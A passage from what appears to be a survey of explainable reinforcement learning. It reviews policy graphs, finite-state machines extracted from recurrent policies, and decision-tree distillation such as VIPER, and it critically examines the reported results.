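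The graphs also stayed small, with the number of nodes growing more slowly than the number of items as the worlds grew from 32 to 1,073,741,824 states. The running time is at worst proportional to the number of transitions and the square of the number of features. But each graph used transitions from half of the non-terminal states, about 268 million states in the largest world. The policies and value functions came from value iteration, an exact method for small problems, so these tests don't show how the errors in a trained network's value estimates would affect the groups.

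### Clusters of network activations

Binary features are a poor fit for agents that see only images. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) grouped the states of such agents by the activations in the network's last hidden layer. The agents were Deep Q-Networks (DQNs), which compute a Q-value for each action from the screen of an Atari game. If two screens produce similar activations in that layer, the network probably treats them alike, however different they look.

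At first they grouped the states by hand. They recorded 120,000 game states with 512 activations each and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together. Then they coloured the map by features such as the ball's position. In Breakout, where the player destroys a wall of bricks with a ball, the clusters showed that the agent's plan is to dig a tunnel on the left and then keep the ball above the bricks. One cluster contained cases where a bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel.

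Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, criticised this manual analysis because it was tedious, relied on an experienced observer and gave no quantitative support for the skills it identified. They automated it with a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), in which clusters of states replace single states and skills replace single actions. A skill is what the agent does between entering one cluster and reaching another, so an arrow can cover many time steps, whereas in an Abstract Policy Graph it always covers one.

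The procedure clusters states with a modified k-means algorithm, using two t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate for each state. Unlike ordinary k-means, the algorithm also uses the order in which the agent visited the states. When it assigns a state to a cluster, it also compares the states visited shortly before and after with the cluster centre, so that a brief detour on the t-SNE map doesn't break up a cluster. For each pair of clusters, the procedure then estimates the probability of moving from one to the other, the move's average length and its reward.

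The researchers build many such models, with 15 to 25 clusters, and choose one by four criteria. The model's values should match the network's, clusters should be compact, moves between clusters should be rare, and the next cluster should be predictable. For the Atari games, none of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better than the chosen one. Baram and colleagues state that they don't claim the result is Markovian.

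Zahavy and colleagues use a small maze to show how strongly the clusters depend on the choice of coordinates. An agent walks to a ball and returns along an overlapping route. Clusters based on position alone mix the outward and return trips. A graph of the robot that ignored the gripper would be useless for a similar reason. When the researchers mirrored the coordinates of the return trip, the clusters matched the agent's skills.

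They also used the graph to predict failure. From 100 recorded games, they estimated one set of transition probabilities for the best games and another for the worst. In 60 new games, they "ejected" the agent as soon as its moves fit the worst games' probabilities better than the best games'. The average score in games without an ejection was higher than the average across all 60 by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest (a submarine game) and 4.7% in Pacman. This shows that the graph can be used to detect games that are going badly, but not how much a human would have gained by taking over, since no human did so in the experiment.

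### Words on the nodes

A reader who sees only a numbered node has to work out which states it contains, so *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) adds descriptions made from predicates. It clusters fewer than 500 recorded steps by state, action and value, using CLTree. This algorithm scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. The tree's leaves mark regions where real points are dense, and cutting the tree higher or lower gives a smaller or larger graph.

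CAPS chooses the height at which the following sum is lowest:

value error + average entropy of the actions within a cluster + α · number of clusters

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a cluster. α sets the penalty for large graphs. The value error compares a cluster's average value with the discounted average value of the clusters that follow it. As printed, this formula leaves out the immediate reward, so even a perfect graph would have a nonzero value error in a task that deducts a point per step.

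CAPS describes each cluster after forming it, using the predicates that are true in more than a chosen share of the cluster's states. It joins two predicates with "and" if they are strongly correlated and do not exclude each other, and with "or" otherwise. For one CartPole cluster, where Hayes and Shah's method gave no description, CAPS described the pole as upright and the cart as moving in either direction and anywhere but on the right. Unlike the feature settings in Topin and Veloso's graphs, a CAPS label does not define its group, and many states outside the cluster may also fit it.

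McCalmone and colleagues tested the graphs with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw one picture from MountainCar and had to find the matching node. After learning the correct node, they had to predict the car's next action. The table shows the share of responses that were correct.

| Explanation | Responses | Node | Action | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
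| No graph | 33 | not asked | 3% | not asked |
| Topin and Veloso's graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues' graph | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract gives a larger gap, 80% against 10%, but those figures cover only the 20 participants per group who took longest. The comparison used only three pictures from a single task, and neither of the other graphs had verbal descriptions. The result is strong evidence that labels help people find their place in a graph, but little evidence about whether CAPS forms better groups. Random guessing among the three possible actions would be correct about 33% of the time, so the participants who had Topin and Veloso's unlabelled graph did no better than chance even after being told the correct node.

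CAPS's fidelity was similar to or higher than that of the two older methods in four of five environments. The exception was a grid world, where Topin and Veloso's method could practically memorise which action belonged to which state.

Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, added two numbers to each node: the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. In MountainCar, the node "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly" is an expected 47 steps from the goal, with a 0% probability of failure. In a second study, they let 50 students ask up to three "what if" questions, and at least 68.2% became more confident that they understood the agent. Confidence is weaker evidence than the correct predictions in the earlier study, since people can become more confident in a wrong idea.

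### Grouping by attention

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) object to grouping states by value or action. They argue that people have no intuition for what a value of 17 means, and that explaining an action by its group is circular if the states were grouped by action. Their method, ASAP, instead groups states by the features the policy needs in each state.

One neural network assigns a state s to a group, and a second layer gives the group an attention map g with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. ASAP then mixes the state with a baseline, usually the start of the episode:

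ŝ = g · s + (1 − g) · s_baseline

In MountainCar the baseline is position −0.5 and speed 0. Suppose that in state s the car is at −0.9 with a speed of 0.02, and the attention is 0 for position and 1 for speed. The mixed state ŝ then has position −0.5 and speed 0.02. If the policy chooses the same action in ŝ, the position wasn't needed for that choice. Training keeps the policy fixed and minimises the difference between its action probabilities in s and ŝ, with extra penalties for large attention values and for states that lie between groups.

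An attention of 0 therefore means that the policy acts as it would with the baseline value, which can happen even if the policy uses the feature. In one MountainCar group, both features have zero attention because the policy acts there as it does at the start. Actions also affect the grouping indirectly, through the probabilities that training is meant to preserve, so ASAP reduces the circularity but probably doesn't remove it.

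To test the groups, Bekkemoen and Langseth assigned each one a single action and used those actions in place of the policy's. They did the same with k-means clusters of network activations and of raw states. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes.

| Environment | Original policy | ASAP | Activations | Raw states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCar | −114.4 | −133.1 | −114.4 | −200.0 |
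| CartPole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 201.5 | 43.9 |
| Acrobot | −73.1 | −96.5 | −88.6 | −500.0 |
| Flappy Bird | 479.8 | 457.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Swimmer | 305.9 | 337.7 | 309.9 | 51.5 |

ASAP needed only five groups to get full points in CartPole and was the only method compared that worked in Flappy Bird, where a bird has to flap at the right moment to pass between pipes. Clustering activations, as Zahavy and colleagues proposed, worked better in MountainCar and Acrobot. In Swimmer, ASAP's groups got a higher return than the policy they are meant to explain, which is another case where return can't be used to measure fidelity.

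Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups by hand after inspecting several runs. The method also needs a small number of features with clear meanings. They left user studies to later work.

### Training for the graph, and recent uses

All these methods explain a policy without changing it. *ATA* (2025), short for Abstract-Train-Abstract, instead trains the agent on abstract states, so that the same action applies across larger regions. It then forms clusters in which all states have the same action. Compared with the best earlier method, the graphs had up to 26.63% higher fidelity, the agents still earned competitive rewards, and users' predictions of the agent became 35.7% more accurate on average. ATA trains this way because larger clusters were observed to correlate with higher fidelity. McCalmone and colleagues assume the opposite for a fixed policy, that more and therefore smaller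 clusters reduce the error. Both can be true if training has already simplified the policy, but the graph then explains the retrained agent rather than a policy already in use.

Other methods simplify the graph's construction by defining its nodes with predicates. Saulières describes a 2024 method by Domenech i Vila and colleagues in which every combination of predicate values is its own node. The method uses the graph to answer Hayes and Shah's three kinds of question. Each label therefore fits its node exactly, though the agent may still act differently in states with the same label. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) extends such graphs to questions about what an agent does, how and why.

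*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the approach to driving. It converts steering and other numerical inputs into manoeuvres such as "turning left", and describes each situation in words, using eleven features. The researchers tried several sets of features and had to keep the number of possible nodes manageable, because a new traffic situation can be looked up only if it matches a node the car has already visited.

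Similar graphs now exist for agents built on language models. *GraphACM* (2026) merges repeated runs of the same task into one graph to find where they converge and diverge. Because an agent may return to the same environment with new information from earlier steps, each node combines the environment with a summary of the relevant history. This makes the Markov assumption more plausible, provided that the summary retains what the agent uses. If the agent is a network with its own memory, researchers can instead build the nodes from its memory states.

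## Finite-state machines from policies with memory

The robot in the first section can sense whether it is carrying a part. Suppose that sensor breaks and the robot observes only its cell. At A3 it should go left if it still has to fetch a part and right if it already has one, but it observes "A3" either way. A table with one action per observation can't produce both actions, so the robot has to remember whether it has picked up a part.

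Recurrent neural networks have such a memory. At each step the network computes features f from the observation and combines them with a memory vector h, a list of numbers carried over from the step before. The result is a new memory vector, which determines the action:

hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, fₜ)  and  aₜ = π(hₜ)

A complete table would need a row for every combination of observation and memory vector. The number of rows would be unlimited, because the vector is continuous and slightly different histories produce slightly different vectors. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, hypothesize that the vector often encodes only a few discrete facts, such as whether the agent has picked up a part. If so, one can round the vectors to a small set of codes and write the policy as a finite-state machine.

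### A Moore machine with three states

They use a Moore machine, a kind of finite-state machine. It has a finite set of states, including a start state, and each state has an action. A table gives the next state for each combination of state and observation. At every step the machine reads the observation, moves to the next state and performs that state's action.

For example, a robot carries parts along a corridor, from a shelf at the left end to a bench at the right end, over and over. It observes only "shelf", "between" or "bench", and its gripper opens automatically at the bench. Three states are enough, named here after their actions:

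| Current state | Observes shelf | Observes between | Observes bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left (start) | Pick up | Left | Left |
| Pick up | Right | – | – |
| Right | – | Right | Left |

The observation "between" leads to "left" on the way to the shelf and to "right" on the way back, because the robot's action also depends on its memory. The dashes mark combinations that never occur.

### Rounding the memory

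Koul and colleagues get from a trained network to such a table in six steps:

1. They run the network and log its features and memory vectors. For Atari games they mix in random actions, so that the log contains more varied situations.
2. They train two autoencoders, one for the features and one for the memory. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In a quantised bottleneck network (QBN), the compressed version is a code whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1.
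3. They insert the two QBNs into the original network, so that features and memory have to pass through the codes.
4. Reconstruction is imperfect, so the new network may play worse. If it does, they fine-tune it to match the probabilities that the original gave to each action. Training it to match only the chosen action was less stable.
5. They run the new network and record each transition: the old memory code, the observation code, the new memory code and the action. These records fill in the machine's table.
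6. They minimise the machine, which means merging states until they have the smallest machine that still behaves the same way on the recorded transitions. They also merge observations that always have the same effect.

A QBN computes b(x) = D(quantise(E(x))), where E is the encoder and D the decoder. The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so few values would settle there and the code 0 would hardly be used. Koul and colleagues instead use

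φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

which is flat at zero. An input of 0.6 gives 0.33, which rounds to 0, while tanh gives 0.54, which rounds to 1. Rounding also has no useful gradient to learn from, so during training they pass the gradient through as if the rounding step weren't there.

A code with 64 units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁰, but only the codes that occur in play become states. Pong produced about 380 of them.

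### Tests against known machines

Koul and colleagues started with tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In the Mode Counter tasks, a hidden mode changes over time, and the agent has to choose the action that matches it. In Amnesia, the current observation reveals the mode. In Blind, the observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the agent has to both use observations and count steps, because only some observations are informative and it has to know when they are due.

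They extracted machines with four bottleneck sizes for each version. In 11 of the 12 cases, minimisation produced the correct machine. For one Tracker network, for example, it reduced the machine from 85 states to the correct 10. In the twelfth case, the network with bottlenecks was 98% accurate, and its machine shrank only from 58 states to 50.

They found the same sensitivity with the Tomita grammars, seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones. One grammar accepts a string if it has an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states. With 16 bottleneck units, the machine shrank from 316 states to four. With 8 units, accuracy was 96% and 115 states remained, so a few errors in the network can make the machine for a simple rule too large to read.

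### Atari

Nobody knew the correct machines for the Atari games, so the test was whether the network with bottlenecks still scored as well as the original. The table shows the results for one of the four bottleneck sizes.

| Game | Original score | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
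| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

Four of the six networks kept their scores. The large loss in Breakout came from a rare situation. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press the fire button to continue, but the network with bottlenecks doesn't press it and the game times out. A QBN learns to reconstruct typical memory vectors, and its average error hardly changes if it fails on a few important ones.

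The small machines seemed to show how each policy used its memory. In Freeway, the agent always goes up. In Bowling, there is only one observation code, so the agent plays a fixed sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, whatever is on the screen. Koul and colleagues point out that this open-loop control isn't obvious from watching the game. In Pong, each observation leads to the same next state regardless of the current state, so they concluded that this policy needs no memory. The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and observations.

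### What minimisation hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), two of whom helped invent this method, re-examined it in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They found that the game frames leading into a single state of a minimised machine had little in common. One state of a Ms. Pac-Man machine branched on frames from the start of the game and from near the end, some with a ghost close by and some without. Minimisation preserves behaviour, but it isn't designed to keep similar situations together.

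The blank cells in the table probably explain much of this. Minimisation can merge two states if they have the same action and no recorded observation sends them to states that must stay separate. A blank cell never counts as a conflict. Suppose a recorded game lasts six steps, each with its own memory code and observation code. The table has 36 cells, at most six of them filled, and no observation has filled cells in two rows. All states with the action "left" can then merge into one, and so can all states with "right". In the resulting machine, the observation alone determines the next action, so the policy appears to have no memory.

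But the unminimised machine is a chain of six states, each leading only to the next. It describes the same game as a fixed list of actions, chosen without observations. Both descriptions reproduce the game perfectly, so the log can't be used to choose between them. Pong looks much like this example, with 380 states and 374 observations before minimisation, so the three or four states of its minimised machine are weak evidence that the policy works without memory.

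### Keeping the decision points

Danesh and colleagues simplify the diagram of the machine without minimising the machine itself. They replace each unbranched sequence of states with one arrow labelled with the sequence's length, unroll loops that the agent runs through only once per visit, and merge parallel arrows between the same two states. They can also collapse the start and end of a game, when actions have no effect. The remaining states are decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

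To find out which features drive a branch, they take two observations, o₁ and o₂, that lead from the same decision point to different states. For each unit of the observation code that differs between the two, they use integrated gradients to divide the difference in its value before rounding, f(o₁) − f(o₂), among the pixels or other inputs. The shares add up to the difference. Averaging the sizes of these shares over all differing units gives a map of what separates the two branches.

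In one Pong machine, a single decision point remained. The agent reached it once per round and then entered one of three loops. The two frames being compared were almost identical. The map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, and the ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds. This difference gave the agent no obvious reason to play differently.

They therefore used a procedure called functional pruning to test whether the branches were necessary. It removes one branch at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the agent down the most common branch instead. If the score doesn't fall by more than a set tolerance, the branch stays out. The table gives the results for the smaller of two bottleneck sizes, with decision points abbreviated as "DPs".

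| Task | States | DPs | DPs after pruning | Score before and after pruning | States if minimised | DPs if minimised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 21, 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 | 19 | 19 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060, 3,060 | 21 | 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 | 30 | 30 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 | 3 | 2 |
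| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1, −80.7 | 3 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.4, 172.2 | 41 | 41 |

The Boxing machine never branches before minimisation, but afterwards it branches in all 19 of its states. In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score. The same was true of agents trained with R2D2, a newer algorithm. The Pong policy, which had appeared to work without memory, can instead work without observations.

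This finding is easy to overstate. The games were deterministic, so a fixed list of actions that works once will always work. Danesh and colleagues argue that a network needn't learn such a list just because one exists. Before pruning, most of their machines did respond to observations. They compare these agents to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. Pruning shows that the choice doesn't affect the score, but the original agent still uses observations to make it. A machine built from recorded games also can't predict what the network would do if something unexpected appeared on the screen.

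The method worked best on CartPole and Acrobot, where the starting position varies. The pruned CartPole machine mostly switches between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right. It changes from left to right when the pole's speed passes a threshold, while the change back also depends on the pole's angle. The LunarLander machine kept nearly all its decision points, and Danesh and colleagues could not describe it concisely. When they added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes produced largely separate sets of states. They suspect either that the extraction needs improvement or that the networks store many separate action sequences and pick the nearest match.

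### Codes without names

A person has to interpret memory codes such as (1, 0, −1). Koul and colleagues did not attempt this for the Atari games. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) also criticize the codes as hard to interpret, although the machines reveal features such as cycles. The maps from Danesh and colleagues narrow down the possible meanings, but a person still has to decide what the highlighted pixels represent.

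Predicates could name the machine's states, as they do for graphs of abstract states. In the corridor example, the machine would be in the state "right" exactly when the predicate "the robot is carrying a part" is true. But memory stores information missing from the current observation, so these predicates have to be computed from the history or from a simulator's full state.

It is easier to start with a meaning and look for it in the network. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the researchers already had an automaton that tracks progress on the task. A linear classifier recovered the automaton's current state from the network's memory with over 99% accuracy for a simulated four-legged robot and 94% in a grid world. This approach can confirm that the network stores something people thought of in advance, but it won't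 reveal a state that nobody expected. A later section describes similar probes of an agent that plays Sokoban.

### Newer extraction methods

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) name three weaknesses of QBNs: the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, memory updates can't be random, and the gradient trick for rounding introduces a bias. They instead train a second network to imitate the first, with a memory that is always one of N states, where the user chooses N.

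The goal is guarantees more than explanations. If both the controller and the model of the environment are finite, software can calculate the expected return exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs. On a network-control task with 117,000 states, the original policy scored −12.56 and a controller with three memory states scored −12.71. A standard algorithm for learning automata from logs needed 11 states and scored −13.76.

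Such a controller is still hard to read with only three memory states, because its action depends on both the memory state and the observation. One of the tasks has about 158,000 observations, and therefore about 474,000 combinations. Extraction also lost more performance when a single policy had to work in many variants of an environment. In one such task, the performance gap widened as the original network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues gave the imitating network a continuous memory, so the limit on memory had caused it.

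A good score on test runs doesn't show that the machine and the network always agree. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) prove that no general procedure can find an input length up to which testing would be enough. Their networks learn arithmetic by imitating an expert that reads and writes symbols on a grid, not by reinforcement learning. To extract a machine, the researchers group memory vectors that lie within a distance ε of each other, and halve ε whenever the groups give contradictory transitions. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote proofs that the extracted machines add and multiply numbers of any length correctly, and the researchers checked them. The proofs apply to the network only if no further run would change the extracted machine. In one experiment the machine stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports that assumption but doesn't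 prove it.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose a different problem because they look back over earlier inputs instead of updating a single memory vector. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences from a random process with four hidden states, clustered their activations into four groups, and measured how far the transition probabilities between groups were from the true ones, with 0 as a perfect match. When the outputs made the hidden state easy to infer, the error was 0.114, against 0.379 for shuffled labels. But an untrained transformer scored 0.120, because its activations already reflected the inputs closely enough to produce nearly the same machine. With harder outputs, the trained network did better than the untrained one (0.221 against 0.271), but with the hardest outputs it did no better than random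 labels.

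## Decision trees and programs that imitate a policy

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no questions about the current state. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the action. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that fits such trees to neural policies. They were more interested in proving properties of a controller, such as that it never loses a game, than in readability. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapted the algorithm to teams of agents.

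### Mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to imitate a policy, is to record what the policy does and fit a tree to the record. But the record contains only states that the original policy (the "expert") visits. During one delivery, the robot from the first section visits twelve states. It is in the bottom row with a part in its gripper in only one of them, when it reaches the bench at B5 and puts the part down. A tree fitted to these states may therefore contain the rule "if carrying a part in the bottom row, put it down", which matches the record perfectly. If the wheels slip and the robot ends up in B3, this rule makes it put the part down two cells short of the bench instead of going right, as the expert would have done.

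One mistake thus takes the robot to a state the record doesn't cover, where another mistake is more likely. Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, corrects this by letting the imitator act while the expert supplies the labels. VIPER builds on it:

1. The expert plays a few episodes, and VIPER stores every state together with the expert's action.
2. VIPER fits a tree to the stored pairs with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.
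3. The tree plays the next episodes. VIPER stores the states the tree reaches, but labels each one with the action the expert would take there.
4. It fits a new tree to all pairs collected so far, and repeats steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds.
5. It returns the tree that did best in validation, which need not be the last one.

The five rules from the first section show why this works. A robot following them keeps driving into the wall at the shelf until the episode stops, so one episode of 50 steps adds 45 copies of the shelf state to the data, all labelled "pick up". The next tree is very likely to choose "pick up" there.

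### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. VIPER instead gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the expert's value and the value of the worst action. If the expert always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the gap between the best and worst Q-values.

Suppose a robot drives through a building, and its decision tree can have only one split. The robot should brake at a doorway and at the top of a staircase, and drive on everywhere else. The invented record below contains 100 steps.

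| State | Steps | Q(drive on) | Q(brake) | Gap | Steps × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear floor | 80 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 80 |
| Doorway | 15 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| Staircase | 5 | −40 | 10 | 50 | 250 |

The split can test for the doorway or for the staircase. Without weights, the doorway split gets 95 of 100 steps right and the staircase split gets 85, so CART chooses the doorway split and the robot drives down the stairs. With weights, the doorway split puts clear floor (total weight 80) and staircase (250) in the same leaf. That leaf's action becomes "brake", which gives an error of 80 and leaves the robot standing still. The staircase split gets only the doorways wrong, an error of 30, so CART now chooses it. The weighted tree agrees with the expert less often than the unweighted tree, but its weighted error is 30 instead of 250.

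VIPER does this without changing CART, by drawing a new training set from the stored states, with each state's probability of being drawn proportional to its weight. In the example, about 69% of the draws would be staircases.

Bastani and colleagues also construct a corridor in which the policy that agrees more often with the expert earns less reward. The expert goes left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left matches the expert in all but one of the states it visits, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the expert almost everywhere, yet earns a reward only slightly smaller than T.

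The proof of a performance bound for the weighted version of DAgger assumes a type of loss function that decision trees don't have, so the method is a heuristic when used with trees. The weight also depends on the worst possible action rather than the one the tree is likely to take, so a state with one disastrous but implausible action gets a high weight even if every plausible mistake there is harmless.

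For networks that output action probabilities but have no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability as its Q-value. The gap between Q-values then measures how strongly the network prefers one action, which may have little to do with how much the choice affects the total reward.

### Proofs about trees

The table gives the sizes and returns of VIPER's trees. Toy Pong is a simplified game in which a wall replaces the opponent, and half-cheetah is a simulated running robot.

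| Task | Nodes | Tree's return | Network's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the maximum possible. In Atari Pong, DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20 the ratio was even larger, with 3,459 nodes for DAgger and 127 for VIPER.

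A tree divides the state space into boxes with one action each. In toy Pong the ball and paddle move in straight lines, so Bastani and colleagues could write the whole game as linear inequalities and have a solver search for a way to lose. The tree had played 50 perfect games, but the solver found a losing one. When the ball starts close to a side wall, the paddle jitters back and forth and sometimes fails to catch it. After they either added a node at the top of the tree or made the paddle one unit longer, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

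Their other proofs are narrower. For CartPole, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole returns to upright. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, so they trained another tree to imitate a classical controller and proved that tree stable for small deviations, again with approximate physics.

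They had no model of Atari Pong, so they calculated only how far the inputs can change before the tree's action changes. This took under three seconds per state. A tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. They ran the tool on a separately trained network because the expert plays from images.

### Whether a proof carries over to the network

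Bastani and colleagues report that the fault that made the tree lose a game of toy Pong was not in the original network. They add that they can't know whether the network has other faults. The proof for the repaired tree doesn't rule these out, because the network may choose a different action in any state the proof relies on.

A proof about the tree applies to the network's play only until the two first choose different actions, because up to that point the tree could have played the same game. Even when fidelity is high, a disagreement is likely in a long game. If the two agree in 99% of states and the disagreements are independent, they have only about an 8% chance of agreeing throughout a game of 250 steps. The proof is therefore useful mainly to someone who replaces the network with the tree, as Bastani and colleagues intended.

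Replacing the network can cause problems that the return does not measure. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, replaced a network that balances a simulated pole with a tree of depth 7. The tree balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. But the tree can only jump between fixed levels of force, whereas the network adjusts its force smoothly. The tree switched the direction of the force at high frequency, which could cause severe wear on a real machine.

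The paper also presents its results as mathematical proof that the pole's swing stays within bounds, but the evidence is a set of test runs. The figures also contradict each other, since the pole reportedly swings to about ±0.5 radians, although an angle beyond 0.209 radians counts as failure.

### Features that suit the task

The pole-balancing tree can be shallow because Al-Tamari and Kadour gave it an extra feature, "pole urgency":

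urgency = θ + K · ω

Urgency is a weighted sum of the pole's angle θ and its angular speed ω, with a constant K as the weight. The direction to push depends roughly on this sum. A standard tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so if urgency is a feature, the tree needs only one split to separate "push left" from "push right". With only θ and ω, it has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase of splits.

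The staircase needs more steps as the allowed error shrinks. If both features are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the boundary is the diagonal of the square, a staircase with n steps needs 2n leaves and misclassifies 1/(4n) of the square. Reducing the error to 5% therefore takes 10 leaves, 1% takes 50, and 0.1% takes 500. If the sum includes a third feature, the tree needs about n² steps instead of n.

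VIPER's trees also grow from 3 nodes for CartPole, which has four inputs, to 9,757 for half-cheetah. The tasks differ in difficulty too, so the number of inputs can't explain all of this growth. The tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes even though it receives the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of pixels.

### Measuring readability without readers

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules behind an action in a deep VIPER tree, but people can't carry out the computation themselves. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues try to measure this difficulty without human participants in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They use the time a processor needs to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision,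 and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

They distilled existing expert networks into about 40,000 policies of four kinds: linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees (which can split on a weighted sum of features) and small neural networks. Then they "unfolded" each policy into a plain Python program without loops or array operations. For example, an unfolded linear policy for MountainCar calculates three scores from the car's position x and speed v (the first is 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575) and takes the action with the highest score. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind had almost the same measurements regardless of size, because optimised library code hid the differences.

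DAgger produced better policies than behaviour cloning in the two groups of tasks where Kohler and colleagues compared them. No kind of policy was best on every task. A small neural network offered the best balance of return and readability in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. Fairly simple programs solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers, and half-cheetah, which has 17, but none solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180. When the researchers trained a model to predict computing time from properties of the task, the number of inputs accounted for 81% of the model's feature importance. It accounted for 36% when they predicted program size.

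It is less clear whether the two stand-ins, computing time and program size, agree with human judgement. Earlier user studies of classification models found trees easier to understand than formulas and neural networks. Trees also do better than neural networks on computing time, but on program size a neural network can do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues count this second result as agreement too, because other researchers have argued that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. With two measures and two opposing expectations, almost any result would have agreed with one of them. Kohler and colleagues also ran no new user study. Neither stand-in reflects whether a reader knows what a feature means, since a processor takes as long to test "Feature 12" as "pole angle".

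### Cutting trees back

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and removes the parts the policy doesn't need. The method runs the tree and counts the visits to each node. It then removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the tree again to measure the return. If the return has dropped too far, it splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately. It also merges any two neighbouring leaves that have the same action.

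In most environments this worked better than limiting the depth or cutting off branches in which one action dominates. In CartPole it reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. In a version of LunarLander with continuous forces, the full tree had an average return of 236.5. The average fell to 137.9 at 116 leaves, then rose to 206.4 at 32 leaves. But it was only 168.2 at 31 leaves, and individual episodes varied by around 100 points or more, so the measured return of the best tree in such a series probably overstates how well that tree performs.

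Pruning can't recover performance lost in the initial tree. In half-cheetah, the tree with 1,024 leaves scored 5,023 points before any pruning, while the network scored 8,898.

A guard based on return is better suited to a tree that will replace the network than to one meant to explain it, since a branch can describe the network correctly without affecting the return. In the building example, pruning could remove the rule about doorways because driving through them changes the return so little. Rarely visited branches may contain responses to emergencies. The losing game in toy Pong never came up in 50 test games, so a node that prevents it could be removed without any drop in the measured return. Ringer and Tokic measure readability only by the number of leaves and say that user studies are still needed.

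### Linear rules in cells

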